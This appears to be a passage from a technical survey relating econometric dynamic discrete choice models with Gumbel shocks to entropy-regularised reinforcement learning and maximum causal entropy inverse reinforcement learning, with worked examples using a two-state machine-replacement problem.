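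Recent theoretical work treats entropy as one regulariser among many. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a decision problem with any of the usual convex regularisers is a linear programme with a convex term added. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) applies the conjugate pair of entropy and log-sum-exp to agents that can't observe the full state.

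*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the regularised value of a policy is also its worst-case value over a set of possible rewards. For the entropy bonus, this means that an opponent adds an extra reward x(a) to each action, subject to Σ exp(−x(a)/σ) ≤ 1, and tries to give the agent as little as possible on average. The opponent's best choice is x(a) = −σ log π(a), which gives the agent an average extra reward of σH(π). Each x(a) equals the average shock of action a when it is chosen. Policies with higher entropy are therefore better protected against an unfavourable choice of rewards from this set.

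### Other shocks, other bonuses

The argument about B(p) used the Gumbel distribution only in its last step. For any other continuous distribution of additive shocks with finite means, B(p) is still the highest average shock a person can receive while choosing actions with probabilities p. B is concave, and an agent who earns B(p) as a bonus chooses actions with the same probabilities as a person with those shocks. Each such distribution therefore has its own convex regulariser, −B, which for Gumbel shocks is minus σ times the Shannon entropy.

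With two actions and normal shocks of standard deviation τ, the bonus is √2 τ φ(z), where φ is the standard normal density and a standard normal draw falls below z with probability p. The next table compares this bonus with the entropy bonus for σ = 1, with τ set so that both kinds of shock have the same variance.

| Probability of the likelier action | Bonus for Gumbel shocks | Bonus for normal shocks |
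|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.724 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.318 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.048 |

The two bonuses are close, which fits Luce's finding that the logit and normal models make nearly the same predictions for two options.

Economists developed this result separately from machine learning. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) traces conditions of this kind to the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem on the slope of the expected maximum. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm derived a version in 2002 for perturbed utility models, in which choices are random because selecting the right action takes effort. Khai Xiang Chiong, Alfred Galichon and Matt Shum applied it to repeated choices in *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models*.

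Geist and colleagues started from the regulariser without asking which shocks might produce it. They showed that any strongly convex regulariser gives a contracting Bellman operator and a unique optimal policy. One less common example they give is the Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σ π(a)²). With this bonus and values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the best probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while the Shannon bonus with σ = 1 gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. An exact zero can help an engineer who wants a robot to avoid bad actions altogether, but it brings back the zero-probability problem for an econometrician.

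Some convex regularisers don't correspond to any distribution of additive shocks, so the converse of the general result is false. With additive shocks, improving one action never makes another more likely, but it can do so under a regulariser that penalises a gap between the probabilities of the two actions. Mai and Jaillet conclude that regularised models strictly include shock models. To cover the remaining cases, they let the shocks in each state follow whichever distribution in a given set is most favourable to the agent, and show that this larger family matches the regularised models exactly.

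## How does maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning reach it?

Unlike the two derivations so far, maximum causal entropy IRL begins without a reward. The analyst knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's feature totals, and picks the most random policy that reproduces those totals. The reward in the soft Bellman equation then comes from the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints that the totals match.

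### The programme

Let f_k(s,a) be the amount of feature k that action a produces in state s. For the two-state machine, feature 1 could equal 1 in a month when the owner keeps a new machine, and feature 2 could equal 1 in a month when the owner replaces the machine. Otherwise they are zero. The expected discounted total of feature k under a policy π is

N_k(π) = E_π Σ βᵗ f_k(s_t,a_t),

where E_π averages over the paths that the policy produces from the demonstrator's starting state s₀. Let μ_k be the demonstrator's average total in the records. The causal entropy of a policy is

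H_c(π) = E_π Σ −βᵗ log π_t(a_t|s_t).

The problem is to choose the policy with the largest H_c(π) among those with N_k(π) = μ_k for every k. Ziebart and colleagues stated it in 2010 for a fixed number of periods T without discounting (β = 1). Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the discount factor.

### From the Lagrangian to the soft Bellman equation

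Give each matching constraint a multiplier θ_k. The Lagrangian is

Λ(π,θ) = H_c(π) + Σ θ_k [ N_k(π) − μ_k ].

The entropy and the feature totals are both expected discounted sums along the path, so they combine into one:

Λ(π,θ) = E_π Σ βᵗ [ r(s_t,a_t) − log π_t(a_t|s_t) ] − Σ θ_k μ_k, where r(s,a) = Σ θ_k f_k(s,a).

Here r is shorthand for a weighted sum of features, with the multipliers as weights, and the derivation hasn't assumed a reward. But the expectation is now the entropy-regularised objective with σ = 1, and the last term doesn't depend on the policy.

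For fixed multipliers, we can find the best policy by working backwards. In the last period, T − 1, the policy has to maximise the average of r(s,a) plus the entropy of the choice in each state. This is the one-state problem from the previous section, so the best probabilities are logit and the maximum is

V_{T−1}(s) = log Σ exp(r(s,a)).

One period earlier, an action brings r(s,a) now and an expected βV_{T−1}(s') next period. Call the sum Q_{T−2}(s,a), and the state poses the one-state problem again. Repeating this for every earlier period gives

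Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s'),

V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s,a)),

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s)),

with V_T = 0. This is the soft Bellman recursion. The subscripts are necessary because a state's value depends on how many periods remain.

Gleave and Toyer reach the same recursion by differentiating the Lagrangian with respect to each π_t(a|s). Every derivative contains the factor βᵗ times the probability of being in state s at time t, which is the same for all actions in s and so doesn't affect the choice between them. If the policy never reaches s, the factor is zero and the derivative places no restriction on π_t(a|s). Choices in such a state affect neither the entropy nor the totals, and the recursion still assigns them probabilities.

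### Why the multipliers are reward weights

Let g(θ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian for given multipliers. By the recursion,

g(θ) = V_0(s₀) − Σ θ_k μ_k.

If a policy matches the demonstrator's totals, the terms with the multipliers vanish and Λ(π,θ) = H_c(π). So for every θ, g(θ) is at least as large as the causal entropy of every matching policy. The dual problem is to find the lowest, and therefore most informative, of these upper bounds.

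The derivative of V_0(s₀) with respect to θ_k is the expected discounted total of feature k under the logit policy π_θ, by the same argument that gave the expected number of replacements for the price. Hence

∂g/∂θ_k = N_k(π_θ) − μ_k.

If g reaches its minimum at some θ, these derivatives are zero there, so π_θ matches every total. Its causal entropy then equals g(θ), and no matching policy can have more. The minimising multipliers are therefore the weights of a reward, and the policy that solves the programme is the best entropy-regularised policy for that reward. The weights are in units where σ = 1. Maximising σH_c instead would multiply them all by σ and leave the policy unchanged.

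Suppose the demonstrator starts with a new machine in the two-state example with β = 0.9, and has discounted totals of 4.84 for months of keeping a new machine and 2.99 for replacements. With both weights at zero, the policy keeps or replaces with equal probability every month, which gives totals of 3.55 and 5.00 and a causal entropy of 6.931. The first total is too low and the second too high, so the analyst raises the first weight and lowers the second. A step of 0.1 times the gaps gives weights of 0.129 and −0.201. Repeating this with small enough steps leads to the original example's rewards, 1 and −1. The policy is then the soft solution found earlier, and its causal entropy is 5.580.

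Each step requires a backward pass through the model, which uses the soft Bellman recursion to compute the choice probabilities, and a forward pass, which computes how often the policy reaches each state.

The multiplier θ_k also measures how fast the largest attainable entropy falls as the demonstrator's total of feature k rises. For replacements, θ is −1, so 0.1 more discounted replacements by the demonstrator would raise the largest attainable entropy by about 0.1. It would rise because the most random owner replaces the machine more often than the demonstrator does.

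Whether the programme is convex depends on the choice of unknowns. Gleave and Toyer, who say that it is not convex in general, write about the individual choice probabilities π_t(a|s). The problem is not convex in these because a feature total in a late period depends on products of the choice probabilities in earlier periods. Ziebart and colleagues call the programme convex because they take those products as the unknowns, which makes the constraints linear. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) also notes that earlier work had put the problem in convex form. The argument above needs only that g has a minimum.

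The dual problem may have no finite solution if the records are short. Suppose the only record covers three months, in which the owner kept a new machine each time and it stayed new. This happens to one in four owners who keep a new machine. The discounted total of feature 1 is then 2.71, but no policy has an expected total above 2.06, so the first weight would grow without bound. The second weight would fall without bound if the records contained no replacements, because every logit policy sometimes replaces the machine. Ziebart and colleagues therefore require totals that some policy can achieve while giving every action positive probability. When this fails, they suggest allowing a small mismatch, which amounts to penalizing large weights in the dual problem.

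They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step demonstrations from an optimal hovering controller with noise added to its actions. One of the older margin methods produced a poor controller, since no cost function makes noisy flight optimal. Maximum causal entropy matched the demonstrator's average cost by design. The controller that was optimal for its estimated costs did better than the demonstrator, because the true costs were quadratic and removing random movement lowers any quadratic cost. The test favoured maximum causal entropy, since its policies for such problems are also an optimal controller plus noise.

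### When the problem never ends

Without discounting, the totals and the entropy are infinite in an infinite-horizon problem. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) explains another difficulty with the 2010 formulation. That formulation solves for the probability of a whole sequence of actions, which over infinitely many periods is a product of infinitely many factors below one.

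Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, maximise the discounted causal entropy subject to matching discounted totals. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) is the journal version, with the same title. They now solve for the policy itself, so the infinite product never appears. The same number of periods always remains, so the time subscripts drop out of the recursion, leaving the soft Bellman equation with σ = 1. Its unique solution gives what Bloem and Bambos call "soft Bellman policies". *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) removes discounting by replacing the sums with long-run averages per period.

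Real records end, so Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a finished record as an endless one that stays in a final state forever. That state needs its own reward. They report that many programs wrongly and implicitly set it to zero, which can produce good imitation for the wrong reason. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward for every step until then is enough to make it look competent. An algorithm whose rewards are always positive can therefore succeed at Hopper without learning anything about the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

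### Why must the entropy be causal?

"Causal" means that the probability of each action depends only on what the demonstrator could know when choosing it. Suppose that someone makes one choice, with σ = 1 and no discounting. The safe action leads to a state worth 1. The risky action leads to a state worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, so both actions have the same expected value. Three ways of adding randomness to the model give three different predictions.

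| Model | Value of safe | Value of risky | Probability of risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus causal entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Reward plus entropy of the whole path | 1 | 1 + log 2 = 1.693 | 0.667 |
| Path probability proportional to exp(reward) × transition probability | 1 | log(½e⁰ + ½e²) = 1.434 | 0.607 |

Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty about the choice. Since the two actions have equal value, the most even choice is a fair coin.

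The entropy of the whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. The risky action gets an extra log 2 because its outcome is uncertain, although the person has no control over that uncertainty. This model gives each of the three possible paths a probability of one third, which makes the risky action twice as likely as the safe one. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra amount "bonus entropy" and says it draws policies towards states with very random transitions.

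Ziebart and colleagues also reject maximising the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. In this example, anyone who sees the final state knows which action led to it, so this entropy is zero for every policy and maximising it would not favour any of them.

Ziebart and colleagues get the third model by applying their 2008 approach to random transitions. The 2008 model assigns a probability to each whole path, and the probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that begin with it. For the risky action, this replaces the expected value of the next state, E V, with log E exp(V), which is never smaller, so the model favours gambles.

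Among people who choose the risky action, the model predicts that 88% reach the state worth 2, though the true chance is 50%. It also predicts that 53% of all people reach that state, which is impossible, because only half would get there even if everyone took the risk. In effect, the model lets the person change the odds, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the true odds. Raising the chance from 50% to 88% increases the expected value from 1 to 1.762, and subtracting the penalty of 0.328 leaves 1.434.

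Gleave and Toyer give a more extreme case, in which the gamble pays 1 or −100 with equal chance and the safe path pays 1. The expected value of the gamble is −49.5. Without discounting, the path model values it at 0.307, because the −100 outcome contributes almost nothing to the average of exp(V). The model therefore predicts that one person in three takes the gamble. With causal entropy, the predicted chance of taking it is about one in 10²².

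In IRL, these errors carry over into the estimated reward. Suppose a demonstrator takes the first gamble, which pays 0 or 2, half the time. Under causal entropy, the estimated reward correctly implies that the demonstrator is indifferent. To reproduce the same behaviour, the path model would need a reward of −0.434 for taking the gamble, and the model with path entropy would need −0.693. An analyst who used either of these two models would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes risk.

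### When the three models agree

If every action leads to a single next state, the transitions have no entropy, and log E exp(V) equals V because there is nothing to average. The three models then give the same choice probabilities, as long as β = 1. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2010 model is identical to the 2008 one in this case. The taxi study is close to this case, since a driver's turn determines the next street.

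With β below 1, the path model differs from the other two even when the transitions are deterministic. Suppose an action leads to a state with two final actions, each with a reward of zero. The soft Bellman equation values that state at log 2 and discounts it, which adds 0.624 to the first action's value when β = 0.9. A path distribution proportional to exp(discounted reward) gives the two paths from that state a weight of 1 each, so it adds the full log 2, or 0.693.

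Without discounting, every complete path with the same total reward is equally likely in the soft model. Suppose a driver can take a tunnel or a bridge, the bridge road later splits into two lanes, and all three routes are equally good. The soft model gives each route a probability of 1/3. Bayesian IRL, which plans with the hard Bellman equation, gives the tunnel 1/2 and each lane 1/4. Rawat and Rust call this uneven split "label bias" and count its absence as an advantage of maximum causal entropy. But the soft model's answer is reasonable only if the lanes are really different options. If they are practically the same, the model overestimates the probability of taking the bridge, as it did with the second cup of coffee.

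### The likelihood

An analyst could ignore entropy and simply estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, using the logit policy π_θ. To see how this relates to feature matching, write the log of a choice probability as

log π_θ(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s).

Now multiply the term for period t by βᵗ, add up the periods, and average over the demonstrator's paths:

L(θ) = E_D Σ βᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t).

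The term for period t contains −βᵗV(s_t). The term for period t − 1 contains +βᵗ times the expected value of V(s_t), given the previous state and action. If the demonstrator's states really follow p, these two have the same average and cancel. The same happens for every pair of neighbouring periods, so the sum telescopes. The rewards remain, together with the value of the first state:

L(θ) = Σ θ_k μ_k − V(s₀) = −g(θ).

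Maximising this weighted likelihood is therefore the same as solving the dual problem, and its gradient is the gap between the demonstrator's totals and the model's:

∂L/∂θ_k = μ_k − N_k(π_θ).

For the machine, with weights of 1 and −1, L is 1.853 − 7.433 = −5.580, which is minus the causal entropy.

The formula for L also explains a guarantee that Ziebart and colleagues prove. Suppose a forecaster must state the probability of each action before it happens, and the loss is −log of the probability given to the action taken. An adversary may choose any behaviour with the demonstrator's feature totals. L depends on the behaviour only through those totals, so a forecaster who uses π_θ has the same expected loss whichever behaviour the adversary chooses. A forecaster who uses any other probabilities has a higher expected loss if the adversary follows π_θ. So π_θ has the smallest worst-case expected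 loss. According to the 2010 paper, the path model lacks this guarantee.

If the reward is a non-linear function of its parameters, such as a neural network, the likelihood is still well defined and its gradient has the same form, with the derivatives of the reward in place of the features. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching justification no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

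The telescoping also requires the average transition in the records to match p exactly, which it never does in a finite sample. If new machines happened to wear out faster in the records than p predicts, the demonstrator's total of feature 1 would be lower, and feature matching would give a weaker estimated preference for keeping new machines. The likelihood conditions on each month's state and depends only on the choice the demonstrator made there, so this bad luck doesn't bias it. Gleave and Toyer regard the two methods as close enough when there are many records.

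### How much should each period count?

Ordinary maximum likelihood, including Rust's likelihood for Zurcher's choices, counts each month equally, whereas the discounted version raises each month's choice probability to the power βᵗ. With β = 0.9, an action with model probability 0.1 enters as 0.1 in month 0 and as about 0.80 in month 22, so the later choice has little effect on the estimate. Gleave and Toyer define this "discounted likelihood" and note that it is not a normalised probability distribution and equals the true likelihood only at β = 1.

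Other sources are less careful about the weighting. Rawat and Rust give the gradient of the equally weighted likelihood as the gap between discounted feature totals, but that is the gradient of the discount-weighted likelihood. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that Rust's gradient and the maximum causal entropy gradient are equal when there is no discounting. For β below 1, they say only that "simple modifications apply" to the objective and the gradient, but a modified objective is no longer the likelihood that Rust maximised.

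The gradient of Rust's likelihood is slightly more complicated. Let N_k(s,a) be the expected discounted total of feature k after taking action a in state s and following π_θ from then on, and let N_k(s) be the same total before the action is known. The gradient is the sum over periods of

N_k(s_t,a_t) − N_k(s_t).

The sum compares each month's choice, with full weight, to the model's expectation in that state. It doesn't telescope, because N_k(s_{t+1}) appears with weight β in one period and weight 1 in the next.

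The weighting matters even when the transitions play no role. Suppose a commuter takes the express train on the first five mornings and the slow train on the next five, and the only feature is whether the commuter takes the express. Weighting the mornings equally gives the express a share of 0.5 and a reward weight of zero. With β = 0.9, the first five mornings carry 63% of the total weight, so the estimated reward weight is 0.527. If the commuter had taken the slow train first, the estimate would be −0.527. The order of the choices doesn't matter in the model, so this difference is noise.

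If the model is correct, both estimators approach the true weights as the number of records grows, because the true probabilities maximise the expected log-likelihood of every period separately. Longer records affect them differently. In the train example, with discounted weights and β = 0.9, even an infinitely long record estimates the express's share no more precisely than 19 equally weighted mornings would. The general formula for this number is (1 + β)/(1 − β), which gives 199 for β = 0.99. Discounting hardly matters for Rust's buses, because with β = 0.9999 a choice after 125 months still has a weight of 0.988.

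Equal weights are therefore better for estimating preferences from a few long records. The discounted version is better for imitation because it matches the discounted totals exactly, which guarantees that the imitator earns the same reward as the demonstrator even if the demonstrator's choices don't follow the logit model. Equal weights don't guarantee this. If the model is wrong, the two estimators can also converge to different rewards as the number of records grows, since the discounted one fits the early periods more closely.

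## What exactly is equivalent, and what differs?

The model with hidden Gumbel payoffs and the model with an entropy bonus each describe an agent with a given reward, so we can compare the two agents in a single theorem. Feature matching does not describe an agent, but we can include it in the comparison once we interpret its multipliers as reward weights.

### The theorem

Two agents face the same states, finite set of actions, transition probabilities, initial state distribution, bounded reward r and discount factor β below 1. The first sees mean-zero Gumbel utility shocks of scale σ, independent across actions and periods, and always picks the best action. The second sees no shocks and earns an entropy bonus with weight λ. If λ = σ, the agents have the same Q, V and choice probabilities, so any given sequence of states and actions is as likely under one agent as under the other.

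The proof takes three steps. Both derivations end in the same equation for Q, which has only one bounded solution, so Q is the same. The logit formula turns the same Q into the same π. The probability of a record is then

P(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) p(s₁|s₀,a₀) π(a₁|s₁) p(s₂|s₁,a₁) …,

and no factor in it differs between the agents. In the two-state machine example, suppose the record begins with a new machine. The owner keeps it, it wears out, the owner keeps it for another month and then replaces it. This has probability 0.825 × 0.5 × 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.103, whichever agent owns the machine.

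Dividing the equation for Q by σ extends Kang's proof for σ = λ = 1 to any scale, because q = Q/σ satisfies

q(s,a) = r(s,a)/σ + β Σ p(s'|s,a) log Σ exp(q(s',a')),

which is the unit-scale equation for the reward r/σ. The condition λ = σ is essential. An owner with shocks of scale 1 keeps a worn machine with probability 0.525, whereas an owner with an entropy weight of 0.5 keeps it with probability 0.470.

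The theorem holds for every reward and every set of transition probabilities, so the agents' choice probabilities still match each other if the price of a replacement doubles or machines start to wear out faster. An experimenter therefore cannot tell the agents apart by varying prices and watching their choices.

### What the normalisations leave free

If all actions and states share a nonzero shock mean, it changes the levels of V and Q but not the choices. If the shock instead averages 0.3 for replacing and zero for keeping, the analyst can't distinguish this from a replacement that costs 0.3 less. Assuming mean-zero shocks therefore amounts to defining r(s,a) as the action's average payoff. If the shocks to both actions average 0.5 higher when the machine is new, the owner has more reason to replace a worn one, which changes the choice probabilities.

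Choices don't identify the scale σ either, because choice probabilities depend only on rewards divided by σ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the entropy weight to 1 and measure rewards and policy values in the resulting units.

Outside information can fix the scale. If the analyst knows that a replacement costs $4,000 and has no other cost to the owner, the price of 1 in the example stands for $4,000, and σ is also $4,000. Without such information, comparing estimates between two people is risky. If one maintenance superintendent's estimated costs are twice another's, the first superintendent's true costs may be twice as high, or the hidden payoffs may be half as spread out.

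### Two vocabularies

The table of symbols in the first section gives both fields' names for π, Q, V and σ. Many other terms also translate exactly, but some match only in part.

| Econometrics | Machine learning | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| flow utility, per-period payoff | reward | exactly |
| agent, decision maker | expert, demonstrator | the same person, who need not be good at the task |
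| multinomial logit | softmax, Boltzmann policy | the same formula |
| average shock of the chosen action | minus the soft advantage, V(s) − Q(s,a) | exactly, if the shocks have mean zero and λ = σ |
| known variables in a linear payoff | features | exactly |
| successive approximations | soft value iteration | the same algorithm |
| structural estimation | inverse reinforcement learning | the same task, usually for different purposes |
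| reduced-form model | imitation learning, behavioural cloning | analogous: both describe behaviour without inferring preferences |

The word "model" also causes confusion. In machine learning, a model-free method is one that doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. It may still assume the entire theory of rewards, shocks and optimal choice, which an economist would call a model.

### A rule that sees the shocks, or a coin

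Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL "nearly isomorphic" to a DDC model with additive, conditionally independent Gumbel shocks. Two structures are isomorphic if one can translate either into the other without losing anything. They don't explain the "nearly", but the difference they return to throughout their survey is the source of the randomness.

In the DDC model, the owner of a worn machine follows a deterministic rule and replaces it if ε(replace) exceeds ε(keep) by more than 0.102. In the entropy model, the owner chooses at random each month, keeping the machine with probability 0.525 and replacing it with probability 0.475. Translating from shocks to entropy discards the rule and the value V(s,ε) of being in a state with particular shocks, and neither can be recovered from the entropy model.

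Kang and colleagues say this difference is not critical because the inferred rewards are identical under both formulations. That is right for estimating rewards, but telling the agents apart requires more than a record of states and choices. At least three other kinds of data could help.

One is a measurement of what the owner saw. If engines described as noisy in a bus company's workshop notes are replaced more often than quiet ones at the same mileage, part of the apparent randomness came from information the owner had and the analyst lacked. The analyst can add the notes to the observed state, but this doesn't settle where the remaining randomness comes from.

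Another is a repeated question, where the owner has to choose again in the same month before anything has changed. If hidden payoffs determine the choice, the second answer is always the same as the first. If the owner tosses the weighted coin again, the two answers agree with probability 0.525² + 0.475², about 0.50. People may repeat an answer just to seem consistent, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement.

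The third difference is the payment an owner would need to switch actions, if someone unexpectedly offered money to do so just after the owner of a worn machine had chosen. With hidden payoffs, the chosen action was the better one, and the owner would want 1.389 on average to switch. This is the mean absolute difference between the two sums Q(a) + ε(a), or 2 log(1 + exp(0.102)) − 0.102. An owner who chose by tossing a coin would want only 0.102 to switch from "keep" to "replace", and nothing to switch from "replace" to "keep".

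Knowing how the agent makes its choices does not always settle the question. *A\* Sampling* (Maddison, Tarlow and Minka, 2014) describes the Gumbel-max trick, in which a computer draws an action with logit probabilities by adding Gumbel noise to each action's value and choosing the action with the largest sum. A program that uses this trick chooses deterministically given shocks it sees, as the person in Rust's model does. However, the noise is not part of the program's reward, while Zurcher's hidden information was presumably about real costs.

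### Costly attention

A third explanation of logit choice is that finding out which option is best takes effort. Rawat and Rust take it from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). A person has beliefs about what each option might be worth and can get more precise information before choosing. This effort lowers the person's payoff by σ times the mutual information between the true values and the choice, which measures how strongly the choice depends on the values.

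Let p(a) be the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over everything the person thinks possible. Mutual information is the average KL divergence of the choice probabilities, given the true values v, from p. For a fixed p, each possible v therefore poses the one-off choice problem with a KL penalty, and the solution is

π(a|v) = p(a) exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ p(b) exp(v(b)/σ).

If the options look alike in advance, all the p(a) are equal and cancel, which leaves the logit formula.

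If the options don't look alike beforehand, the person's beliefs about them affect the choice. Suppose σ = 1, a safe option is worth 0, and a risky one is worth either 1 or −1. If the person thinks both values are equally likely, they choose the risky option 73% of the time when it is worth 1, as in the logit model. If they believe the chance of the good value is 40%, that falls to 52%. If they believe it is below about 27%, they don't check and never choose the risky option. An experimenter who changes people's beliefs while holding the true values fixed can therefore distinguish costly attention from hidden payoffs.

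The attention model also handles the second cup of coffee better than the logit model. A person who knows that two cups are identical has no reason to use attention to tell them apart, so adding a second cup doesn't raise the total probability of choosing coffee.

Rawat and Rust point out that this is a one-shot model. In a repeated problem, what the person learns today is still useful tomorrow, so their beliefs become part of the state. The analyst can't see those beliefs, and conditional independence rules out hidden variables that persist in this way. Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Matějka solved a class of dynamic attention problems in 2017. Their choice rule resembles dynamic logit but has a bias towards a default. It fits choice data as well as dynamic logit does but makes different predictions when the environment changes.

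Some IRL research already models attention as costly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 study by William Hoiles and colleagues that tests whether commenting on YouTube is consistent with a reward function and a cost of information, and estimates both.

### Who gains from a better rule?

Suppose a manager or a program runs the two-state machine by the hard-optimal rule, always keeping a new machine and always replacing a worn one. This rule ignores the shocks, so they average zero, and the value of starting with a new machine is 3.793.

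Whether the owner is better off depends on how we explain the earlier choices. If the shocks were real payoffs, those choices were worth 7.433, of which 5.580 came from the shocks. If the shocks were mistakes, only the observed rewards count, and the choices were worth 1.853.

| Explanation of the randomness | Value of the owner's choices | Value under the imposed rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
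| Hidden payoffs | 7.433 | 3.793 | −3.640 |
| A taste for varied choices | 7.433 | 3.793 | −3.640 |
| Mistakes | 1.853 | 3.793 | +1.940 |
| Effort of choosing precisely | 0.502 | 3.793 | +3.291 |

In the last row, the owner loses utility equal to σ times the KL divergence of their choice probabilities from those of a fair coin. A uniform reference policy always leaves the choices unchanged and lowers the value by a constant, here 6.931. In this row, following the imposed rule is assumed to take no effort.

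The shocks may be partly hidden payoffs and partly mistakes. If a fraction w of every shock is a real payoff and the rest is a mistake, the owner's choices are worth 1.853 + 5.580w. The imposed rule is worth 3.793, so it does harm if w is more than about 0.35.

Whether a new option helps or hurts the owner can also depend on whether the shocks are utility or mistakes. Suppose a second workshop offers the same replacement at the same price. The logit model gives this option its own shock, so the probability of keeping a worn machine falls from 0.525 to 0.406, and V(new) rises from 7.433 to 9.790. If the shocks are mistakes, the owner replaces too often, and the value of the choices falls from 1.853 to 0.941.

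Van der Laan and colleagues, for example, adopt one of these answers by defining the value of a policy as its expected discounted reward r, without shocks or entropy. This measure suits a designer who cares only about r, but not an owner who actually receives the hidden payoffs.

Asking whether the owner would accept the imposed rule wouldn't settle the matter either. The soft Bellman equation describes someone who treats future shocks as benefits when planning, so this owner would refuse the rule even if an outside observer had good reason to call the shocks mistakes. An owner who recognised them as mistakes would plan differently and make different choices.

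### Softmax on the ordinary Q

In Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir modelled the expert's choices with

π(a|s) = exp(αQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s,b)),

where Q* solves the hard Bellman equation. The number α, which corresponds to 1/σ, expresses the analyst's confidence that the expert can pick actions with high values. The formula looks like the logit choice rule, but this expert plans as though every later choice will be perfect.

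A consistent model of someone who expects to make mistakes and gets nothing from them defines Q as the expected discounted reward of taking an action and then following the logit probabilities, with no entropy bonus. Those probabilities in turn depend on Q. For the two-state machine with σ = 1, the three models give different choice probabilities.

| What the owner expects of future choices | Probability of keeping, new | Probability of keeping, worn |
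|---|---|---|
| Shocks that bring real benefits (soft Bellman equation) | 0.825 | 0.525 |
| Perfect choices (hard Bellman equation) | 0.799 | 0.440 |
| Mistakes that bring no benefit | 0.810 | 0.475 |

These differences disappear if today's action doesn't affect the next state.

The choice of model also affects the estimates. Suppose the owner follows the hard-Q rule, and an analyst with plenty of data fits the soft Bellman equation, taking only the reward for keeping a worn machine as known. The analyst will estimate the price of a replacement as 0.68 instead of 1 and the reward for keeping a new machine as 1.16 instead of 1. The fit doesn't reveal these errors, because the model can still match both probabilities exactly.

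Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of simulated expert learned by Q-learning but stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. Neither kind of expert was built to follow the exponential formula, so the test shows that the method is somewhat robust to a wrong model of the expert's mistakes.

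#### The taxi comparison

The 2008 taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues, which compared softmax on the ordinary Q with maximum entropy on real behaviour, is mainly of historical interest here. Later accounts report its main result differently. Rawat and Rust write that the maximum entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a holdout sample, but the original table gives 78.79% as the average overlap in distance, not the share of routes predicted. The model matched at least 90% of the distance on only 52.98% of the 7,403 test trips.

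| Model | Average distance in common | Trips matching at least 90% of the distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax on the ordinary Q, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax on the ordinary Q, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

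The "cheapest route" row takes the costs that the softmax model learned and predicts the route that minimises them. Maximum entropy scores about one percentage point higher than this baseline on distance and two higher on matched trips. Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's improvements over all the other models are statistically significant.

The gap in log probability looks larger and means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's actual route about 2.9 times as much probability. However, Ziebart and colleagues trained that model on a restricted class of reasonably good routes, which may explain part of the advantage. The paper also describes this column inconsistently, as covering the training trips in the text but the withheld trips in the caption.

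Planning with the soft equation did better in the comparison than planning with the hard one, though only slightly for predicting routes. The comparison doesn't show whether the drivers had hidden reasons, made mistakes or picked routes at random.

### Continuous actions

The theorem covers only finite lists of actions. Suppose the owner can spend any amount between $0 and $1,000 on servicing the machine, and every amount has value zero. If the analyst allows 10 possible amounts and gives each an independent mean-zero Gumbel shock with σ = 1, the expected maximum is log 10 = 2.303. With 100 amounts it is 4.605, and with 1,000 it is 6.908. The expected maximum grows without limit as the list gets finer, because each new amount adds another chance of a large shock. The choice probabilities, however, approach a uniform distribution over the range.

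An infinite value would distort a dynamic problem. A state with a continuous range of actions would be infinitely better than one with a short list, so the agent would accept any finite loss to reach it.

Maddison, Tarlow and Minka solve this with a Gumbel process, which assigns a random maximum to each set of actions instead of a separate shock to each action. Maximums over sets that don't overlap are independent, and the maximum over two sets combined is the larger of their two maximums. With finitely many actions, this reduces to independent Gumbel shocks. John Dagsvik had developed a theory of continuous choice from processes of this kind in a 1994 economics paper.

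One way to build the process is to imagine that each month brings a random collection of opportunities, each with its own action and shock. Let the number of opportunities with a shock above x, among actions in a range of length ℓ, follow a Poisson distribution with mean ℓ exp(−(x − m)/σ). The maximum is at most x if there are no such opportunities, which has probability

exp(−ℓ exp(−(x − m)/σ)).

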